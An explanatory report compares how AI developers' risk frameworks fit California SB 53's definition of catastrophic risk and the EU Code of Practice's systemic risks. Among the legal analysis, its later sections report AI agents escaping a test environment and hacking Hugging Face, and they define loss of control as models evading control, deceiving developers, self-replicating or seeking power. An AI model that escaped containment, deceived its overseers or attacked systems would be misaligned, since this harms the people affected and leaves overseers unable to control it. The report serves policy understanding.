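# How AI developers matched their own risk categories to the legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk

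## The two laws, the companies and their documents

In 2025 California and the European Union each introduced rules on the most serious dangers of the most capable AI models. Developers of those models must assess the dangers and document how they do so. California's law, SB 53, concerns "catastrophic risk", while the EU's AI Act concerns "systemic risk". A code of practice drawn up under the Act explains how to assess systemic risk. The two terms have separate legal definitions and cover different dangers.

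The large developers had been publishing their own lists of dangerous capabilities since 2023. The lists differed between companies, and none matched what the laws later required. Each developer therefore had to fit its own categories to the legal ones and decide, for instance, whether a model that automates AI research belongs under a legal heading about loss of control. The developers concerned are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind), along with Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

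### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, although the National Law Review notes that some provisions do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the law's heavier duties.

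The statute's main requirement is that the developer write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe ten matters, including the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute lets the developer choose the thresholds.

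Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

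Much of the California law's force comes from requiring large developers to "comply with" their own published frameworks. It also bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can sue over violations, and *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for each, a small sum for companies of this size. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, saw its value in preventing developers from quietly dropping their safety commitments as models grew more capable or competition increased.

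### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below this threshold as having systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test. It gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

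The Act states the duties briefly: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice*, whose final version dates from 10 July 2025, gives the detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter (called "the Code" below) deals with systemic risk.

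A signatory of the Code writes a safety and security framework for the Commission's AI Office, and then a report on each covered model. Measure 4.1 of the Code, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires the signatory to define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Measure 4.2, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), makes the decision to develop or release a model depend on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also drafted a sample framework for signatories, with tiers and matching safeguards for each of the Code's four named risks: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials), loss of control and harmful manipulation (METR, 2025).

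The document a signatory publishes may be only a summary of what it gives the AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes itself as the "publicly available summary" of the company's EU framework. Outside comparisons of the companies' EU categories therefore rely partly on summaries.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. The chapter is "a way of complying" with them, according to a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A signatory can use the Code as evidence that it meets the Act's requirements, while a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

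Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, as PPC Land reported that July. The Act still applies to any covered model that Meta places on the EU market.

### Voluntary frameworks and capability thresholds

A voluntary framework is a developer's own policy for finding out whether a model has become dangerous and deciding what to do if it has. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve developers that had done so. In the findings that open SB 53,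 California's legislature stated that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the developer says it will apply further safeguards. To set one, the developer starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model to severe harm. The threshold is the ability the model would need for harm to occur that way. Staff test the model for that ability before release, and often during training. If the model has it, the developer must strengthen its defences against misuse or theft, or hold the model back.

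One typical threshold in Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The threshold describes the model's ability and the person it would help, but includes no number of deaths or sum of money. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

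The companies use different terms for their risk thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. It also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, while its newer document for regulators has numbered tiers. Because tests can miss things, the companies also leave a margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level between rounds of testing. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as being over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

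METR compared the twelve policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. The threats that appeared most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some developers tested for the ability to persuade people on a large scale, or for models that copy themselves or deceive their developers.

### The documents

SB 53 and the Code did not require companies to write a new document from scratch. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate compliance framework and kept their voluntary one, partly so that they could keep using their own definitions in it. Google and Meta each revised their existing framework.

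Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The framework is its compliance document for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic (2026) records a complete rewrite of that policy in February 2026, as version 3.0, and three further versions by the end of May. METR's index, *Published company policies*, already lists a version 3.4.

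Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in the previous version, from September 2025. Version 3.1 doesn't refer to either law, except that SB 53 appears in the web address of an Anthropic page cited in a footnote. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI tentatively welcomed the absence of a separate compliance document and thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had not needed theirs.

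OpenAI published the last of the three, its Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. It serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary for the Code. OpenAI (2026) said that the foundation of its approach is still the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025.

Meta published its current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026. It is the second version of a document previously titled the *Frontier AI Framework*, and Meta presented the new section on loss of control as one of the main additions.

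xAI has issued three texts in under a year. The first was a Risk Management Framework of August 2025. On 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, the company replaced it with xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which declares compliance with the California law and sorts risks into just two categories, malicious use and loss of control. The current version took effect on 30 June 2026. In it xAI (2026) adopted the Code's four named risks and credited the Code for the terminology.

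The Microsoft and Amazon texts are older. Both companies published their frameworks in February 2025, and METR used them in its comparison that December. Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's compliance document are both titled Frontier Governance Framework but are otherwise unrelated.

The cluster of dates in the first half of 2026 reflects the American and European deadlines. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached. It also found that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

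The table below shows which risks each company lists. "Named" means the risk is one of the document's risk areas or an explicit part of one. "Named but exploratory" means the company calls its threshold or tiers for that risk "exploratory". "Absent" means the risk is not on the company's list of risk areas. The entries for Anthropic are based on the list in its December 2025 announcement, and those for Microsoft and Amazon are based on METR's comparison from the same month.

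| Document | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | named | named | named, with sabotage | absent from the announcement | absent from the announcement |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | named | named | named, as misalignment | named but exploratory | named |
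| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | named | named | named but exploratory | named but exploratory | named, within loss of control |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | named, chemical and biological only | named | named | absent | absent |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | named | named | named | named | absent |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | named | named | absent under that name | absent | named, within "advanced autonomy" |
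| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | named | named | absent | absent | named |

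## California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" but lets each developer set its own thresholds. The definition sets a level of harm and lists what the model must be doing when the harm occurs. This list causes most of the difficulty in matching company categories to the law.

### The wording

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to either of two levels of harm:

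- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people; or
- property damage or loss of more than $1 billion.

The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model is doing at least one of three things:

- (A) providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense, which is a kind of fraud);
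- (C) "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The statute defines "property", which may be tangible or intangible, and the terms for models, developers and deployment, but not "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "incident", "expert-level" or "cyberattack". No California agency has a general power to define these words by regulation. The law firm Cooley contrasts California with New York on this point in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The developer is therefore the first to interpret the words, when it writes its framework, and a court would interpret them only if someone sued.

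"Foreseeable and material" concerns likelihood. In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one a reasonable developer would anticipate, and a material risk is one large enough to affect a decision. The statute sets no probability threshold for either term. Most people would call a one-in-a-hundred chance of mass death material but might hesitate over one in ten million.

A model can pose a catastrophic risk before any customer uses it, because the definition covers "developing, storing, using or deploying" a model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so "using" covers the company's own use of a model it has not released. "Storing" presumably covers a model that is stolen from the company's servers.

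"Materially contribute" is a weaker test than "cause". If a group releases a pathogen, the group causes the deaths, but a model that supplied the steps the group couldn't work out itself may well have materially contributed to them.

The threshold of "more than 50" people is most naturally read as counting deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. Harm to people and damage to property are not added together, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither threshold.

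The sentence is slightly ambiguous about whether "a single incident" limits both kinds of harm or only the property losses just before it. The legislative record suggests that it limits both. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists the casualties and the dollar figure and then states that "such harm" must arise from a single incident.

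### Harm and conduct together

A risk has to meet both halves of the definition, the level of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on the law mistakenly listed the level of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, any expert-level help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk, however few people it was likely to hurt, and so would any event with 51 casualties in which a model played a part.

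The statute's wording doesn't allow this. The harm must arise from an incident that involves the model doing something on the list. The law firm Wilson Sonsini interprets the statute this way, as do the committee's September analysis and *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Suppose a hospital relies on a model that miscalculates drug doses, and 200 patients die. The harm is four times the statutory threshold, but the model did not help with a weapon, commit a listed crime or escape anyone's control, so the risk of such an event isn't "catastrophic" under California's definition.

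The condition about human oversight in item (B) applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes, so a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help falls outside (B). Because a model can't be guilty of a crime, (B) covers conduct that would be one of the four crimes if a human did it. But murder and theft depend on a state of mind, and SB 53 doesn't specify what state of mind to imagine for the hypothetical human. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had specified a human "with the requisite mental state".

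Items (A) and (C) have no condition about human supervision. Under (A), help with a weapon counts whether or not a person supervises the model, which makes sense because that person would be the one seeking the weapon. Under (C), a model that evades its user's control qualifies even if the developer could still shut it down.

### The exclusions

Three exclusions follow the definition, and a fourth has a section of its own.

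The exclusion most relevant to company testing concerns public information. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the model outputs and that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This excludes risks from a model repeating what a textbook or website already contains. A developer can't excuse its model on the ground that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, because the other source can't be a foundation model.

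How much else the exclusion removes depends on the meaning of "substantially similar". A hundred published papers may together contain everything in a weapons protocol, even if none of them resembles it. The September analysis suggests that the assembled protocol should still count toward catastrophic risk. It contrasts a search engine, which might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesize that information and guide a user through manufacture. On this view, the danger comes from selecting and ordering the information and troubleshooting the process, which the exclusion doesn't cover. The exclusion has little bearing on (B) and (C), which concern a model's actions more than the information it provides.

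The second exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". For example, a developer would not have to treat it as a catastrophic risk that a federal agency might lawfully use its model in a military cyber operation that destroys $2 billion of an adversary's property. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or anything that state or foreign governments do. Under a separate clause near the end of the Act, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

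The third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, where the model did not materially contribute. An example would be a factory control program that uses a model only to write its daily log and fails for reasons unrelated to the model. This exclusion seems to add little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. It may be meant to reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

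The last exclusion is that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. Shares are intangible property, which the statute's definition of property includes. A large listed company can lose several billion dollars of market value in the hour after it announces a break-in, so without the exclusion, a break-in that did almost no damage could reach the $1 billion threshold. The exclusion covers only loss of value, so a model that stole the shares themselves would presumably still have caused a loss of property.

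### Two invented cases

For example, a model running without supervision could break into the control system of a water-treatment plant and release chlorine gas, seriously injuring 60 people. If this risk is foreseeable and material, it meets the definition because a single incident would seriously injure more than 50 people and the model would carry out a cyberattack with no human oversight. The definition does not require deaths or property damage in such a case.

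Small changes to the facts would change whether the incident meets the definition. If the 60 people have sore throats and go home the same evening, their injuries are probably not serious. If a plant engineer asked the model for valve settings and the model got them wrong, the 60 people are still in hospital, but the model did none of the things on the list. If a human attacker directed the model at each step, (B) no longer applies.

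Suppose that a model, again running by itself, cheats 2,000 people out of $1 million each over a year, with a different lie for each victim. The risk of these frauds is not a catastrophic risk, even though theft by false pretense is on the list and the losses total $2 billion, twice the statutory level. Each fraud is a separate incident, and each loss is a thousandth of what the statute requires.

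The drafting history weighs against treating the whole campaign as a single incident. In July 2025 the bill referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the Legislature later removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". A court would need a good reason to read them back in. It could still be argued that the campaign is a single incident because one model carried it out by one method, and courts must construe the Act "liberally" in line with its purposes. Cases in between are harder. If the model broke into one payment network and emptied 2,000 accounts in an afternoon, that looks much more like one incident, even though the victims and the sums are the same.

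### Where the numbers and the list came from

SB 53 descends from SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm". In the version of June 2024, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes, there were four kinds:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
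- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or in several related ones;
- the same level of harm from a model that autonomously commits what would be a serious or violent felony;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" already contained most of the list California later adopted in SB 53. However, it gave no number for "mass casualties", set a dollar figure half as high, and ended with an item that left the list open. SB 1047 would also have given its term more legal force by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains no such ban and uses its definition mainly to determine what developers must write about and report.

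In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and he called for regulation based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not dispute that catastrophe was possible. He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. The next month, Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53, which had covered whistleblowers and public computing, into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations.

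The definition in that July draft was close to the final one but had two steps instead of one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the hearing of 16 July, a catastrophic risk had to involve more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to arise from an incident, scheme or course of conduct "involving a dangerous capability". A separate definition listed the dangerous capabilities: the capacity to give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", to commit certain crimes "with limited human intervention", and to evade the control of the developer or user.

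In early September the Legislature merged the second definition into the first. The entries on weapons and on evading control kept nearly the same wording, but those on cyberattacks and crimes became narrower. The final text no longer mentions assisting in a cyberattack, and it requires that there be no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the earlier text required only "limited" human intervention. The July list of crimes included any "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson and kidnapping; the final list replaces that phrase with murder and assault.

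The July text also covered what a model had the capacity to do, while the final text covers an incident in which the model is doing it. This change matters for company frameworks because most are based on capability thresholds, which measure capacity and would have fitted the July wording almost directly. The final Act still requires a framework to set thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so the developer has to reason from a measured ability to an incident, its cause and its casualties.

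The threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which widened the definition, while almost every other change narrowed the bill. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of independent audits and new exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity.

The same analysis explains why the Legislature included a list of conduct. The working group had advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. Committee staff argued that each item on the list was a marginal risk because doing any of them would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed.

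The argument works well for weapons but less well for theft and extortion, which have never required much expertise. For those crimes, the staff argued instead that models can now act with little or no human prompting. For cyberattacks, the argument doesn't match the enacted text. The staff wrote that a large attack once took "the acumen of a skilled computer scientist" and that a model can now write the malicious code. The July draft covered this kind of help to a human attacker, but (B) in the enacted list does not.

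From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which the state has no routine procedure for revisiting.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first used a different definition, then adopted California's. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The harm also had to come through either a CBRN weapon or a model acting with no meaningful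 human intervention in a way that would be a crime.

New York's definition of critical harm was in some respects broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The crimes it covered included any offence in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such an offence. A model evading control was not by itself a route to critical harm, although developers had to test for it.

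The original was much stricter about causation when a person used the model to cause harm. If a terrorist used it, the harm would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the terrorist's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Few misuse scenarios would pass the second test, because a developer can foresee that someone might use its model for mass murder without thinking it probable.

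Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusions and the equity rule. It omits the original act's passage on intervening human actors, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the result as a broad standard in both states. The replacement text also drops the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Cooley points out.

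The two invented cases come out differently under the successive texts:

| Text | People | Money | Can separate incidents add up? | One attack, 60 serious injuries | 2,000 frauds of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024) | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | yes, for related cyberattacks | unclear | unclear |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | yes, within one scheme or course of conduct | no | yes, if one scheme |
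| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | yes, no single-incident rule | no | yes |
| SB 53 as enacted, RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | no | yes | no |

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer can use the same categories in California and New York, though New York's regulator, unlike California's, will have broad power to make rules under the Act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

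### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a second defined term, "critical safety incident", for events that a developer must report to the state. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
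3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Developers have to assess catastrophic risks in advance, while most critical safety incidents are harms that have already happened. The first and third kinds of incident also require less harm than a catastrophic risk does, since a single minor injury is enough. Property damage counts only under the second kind, and only if it exceeds $1 billion. The fourth kind requires no harm, but it counts only if the developer judges that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

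Under these provisions, a developer therefore has no duty to report the theft of even the world's most capable model's weights until someone is hurt. The July draft would have made any unauthorized access to the weights reportable, along with any loss of control that damaged property and any real deception of the developer, whether or not it raised the risk of catastrophe. The New York State Senate's original RAISE text also covered near misses, such as stolen weights or a model acting on its own initiative, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted California's high reporting threshold and warned that governments might learn less as a result. New York has since adopted California's four kinds of reportable incident, but with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

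The part of the Act that protects whistleblowers has its own version of both definitions. It refers to "foundation models" in general, with no minimum computing power, and its first kind of incident includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage. An employee of a frontier developer may therefore be protected when disclosing a danger from a smaller model that the company's own framework does not have to cover.

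In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On the facts reported, the models had carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of listed conduct. But nobody was injured, and the known damage was the exposure of five customer datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called the omission a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

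California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the hack in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state seeks $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation of the competition law, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. SB 53's third kind of reportable incident would include any of these only if it caused a death or an injury.

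## The EU's definition of systemic risk and the Code's four named risks

The AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms, without specifying a number of casualties, a sum of money or a list of things a model must be doing. The Code turns that definition into a procedure in which signatories must always assess four named risks and must also search for others. These four remained after a longer list was cut, and participants in the drafting disagreed sharply about what belonged on the longer list.

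### The wording of Article 3(65)

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, reproduce the Act's definition at the head of their appendix on systemic risks. They are the independent experts, known as the chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has four elements:

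- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on at least one of five things: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

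The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard rises as the best models improve. An ability that only the leading models had in 2025 may be common by 2027, and a risk tied to it could stop counting as "systemic" even if it is just as dangerous.

The words "specific to" are harder to interpret. They presumably mean that advanced capabilities add substantially to the risk. If they meant that only the most advanced models could create the risk, hardly anything would qualify, since people were making nerve agents and breaking into computers long before language models existed. The main legal question in the dispute over the Code's list became how much advanced capabilities must add to the risk.

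The definition refers to the market because the AI Act is a kind of product-safety law, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, and the EU regulates products largely through its powers over the single market. The definition gives no figure for a "significant" impact.

The value chain consists of the businesses that build on a model and their customers. A flaw in the model can pass into every product built on it. This element fits a biased hiring tool more naturally than a single nerve-agent attack, although a model that helps with weapons might give the same help through every product that contains it.

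### How a signatory identifies systemic risks

The Code distinguishes between a risk's type, characteristics and sources, which company documents often conflate. The type is what would be harmed. The characteristics, which the Code calls the risk's "nature", are how the harm would unfold. The sources are the features of the model or its surroundings that could cause the harm.

The Code lists five types of risk, taken directly from Article 3(65), and gives examples under them that signatories "will draw upon". The examples include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, discrimination, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They also include risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes.

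Three characteristics are "essential", and they restate the definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Six more are "contributing". A risk is more likely to be systemic if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with the model's reach;
- materializes faster than people can respond;
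- sets off further risks;
- is hard to reverse;
- lets a few people or events do disproportionate damage.

Samwald and colleagues divide the sources of systemic risk into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as operate autonomously, evade human oversight or automate AI research. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as hallucinate, discriminate or resist changes to its goals. Affordances and other sources concern the model's situation, such as which tools it can use, how many users it has, and how easily someone could steal it or remove its safeguards. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other factors, and describes these lists as non-exhaustive.

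Under Measure 2.1, a signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic, starting from the five types. It must consider incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses the characteristics and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. It also adds the four "specified systemic risks", regardless of the results of this analysis.

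The earlier example of a hospital model that miscalculates drug doses shows how the search works. The type of risk here is a risk to public health. The Code lists both of its sources, "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity and inappropriate use of the model as one of the other factors. If many hospitals buy products built on the same model, the error can spread along the value chain.

It is unclear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Weaker models make more arithmetic mistakes, which suggests that it isn't. But a signatory could argue that the risk does depend on advanced capabilities, because hospitals would trust only an advanced model with drug doses. The signatory has to make this judgement under the Code, whereas California's definition excludes the case outright.

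For every risk it identifies by either route, the signatory develops scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Its report to the AI Office on each model must describe how it searched for risks as well as what it found, even if it found none beyond the four specified risks.

### The four specified risks

The Code's definition of **CBRN** risk covers enabling "attacks or accidents", and it extends to "materials" as well as weapons. A model may contribute by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or by significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. The definition therefore includes helping a novice make a weapon they otherwise couldn't, and helping an expert make a more harmful one. California's item (A), by contrast, requires help in creating or releasing a weapon, so it would not obviously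 include a laboratory accident in which nobody meant to make one.

The Code defines **loss of control** as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers loss of control for any reason, whereas California's item (C) requires the model to evade control, which suggests that the model acts to escape.

The definition names several possible origins of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The automation of AI research is not itself one of the four specified risks, but that last phrase includes it as a possible origin of loss of control.

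**Cyber offence** covers enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The Code gives automated discovery of software vulnerabilities as an example. The definition therefore covers a model that helps a human attacker who directs every step, a case that the enacted version of California's item (B) does not cover. The Code's definition excludes small or crude attacks.

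**Harmful manipulation** has no counterpart in California's list. The Code defines it as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets may be "large populations" or people who take important decisions, such as a head of government. The means are persuasion, deception and personalized targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

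### Acceptance criteria in place of a fixed level of harm

California's statute fixes the level of harm and lets developers set their own capability thresholds. The Code lets a signatory decide both what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, but Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to explain how its criteria ensure that each systemic risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. The criteria must include a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate what the model can do.

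The estimates behind this judgement can be in words or numbers. Samwald and colleagues give three example formats: a score such as "moderate", a grid of probability against impact, and a numerical version of that grid, with blanks for the probability range in percent and the damage range in euros.

For the four specified risks, the signatory's criteria must include tiers of model capability. For other risks it identifies, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was stricter. It required a tier defined as unacceptable for every identified risk, and tiers that followed "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The chairs removed the common scale in the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), saying that it contradicted the flexibility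 they had given signatories to define tiers differently. Two companies can therefore set different thresholds for the same risk and both comply, if they justify their choices.

The third draft gave an example of a tier for cyber offence, in which a model reaches the unacceptable tier when it can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's cyber organization, at no higher cost than human experts. The chairs said the example was meant to show the structure of a tier and that they were not endorsing its content.

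Both drafts let companies define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm. The final Code requires companies to define them by capabilities and lets them add the other measures. Companies' existing capability thresholds therefore fit the Code's format much better than they fit California's definition, which concerns incidents.

The Code's appendix on systemic risks also has no single-incident rule, and no exclusions for publicly available information or losses in share value. The two invented cases used for California are harder to classify under the Code. The model that breaks into a water-treatment plant and releases chlorine gas raises a risk of cyber offence against critical infrastructure, whether 60 people are hurt or six. It is unclear whether an attack on one plant is "large-scale".

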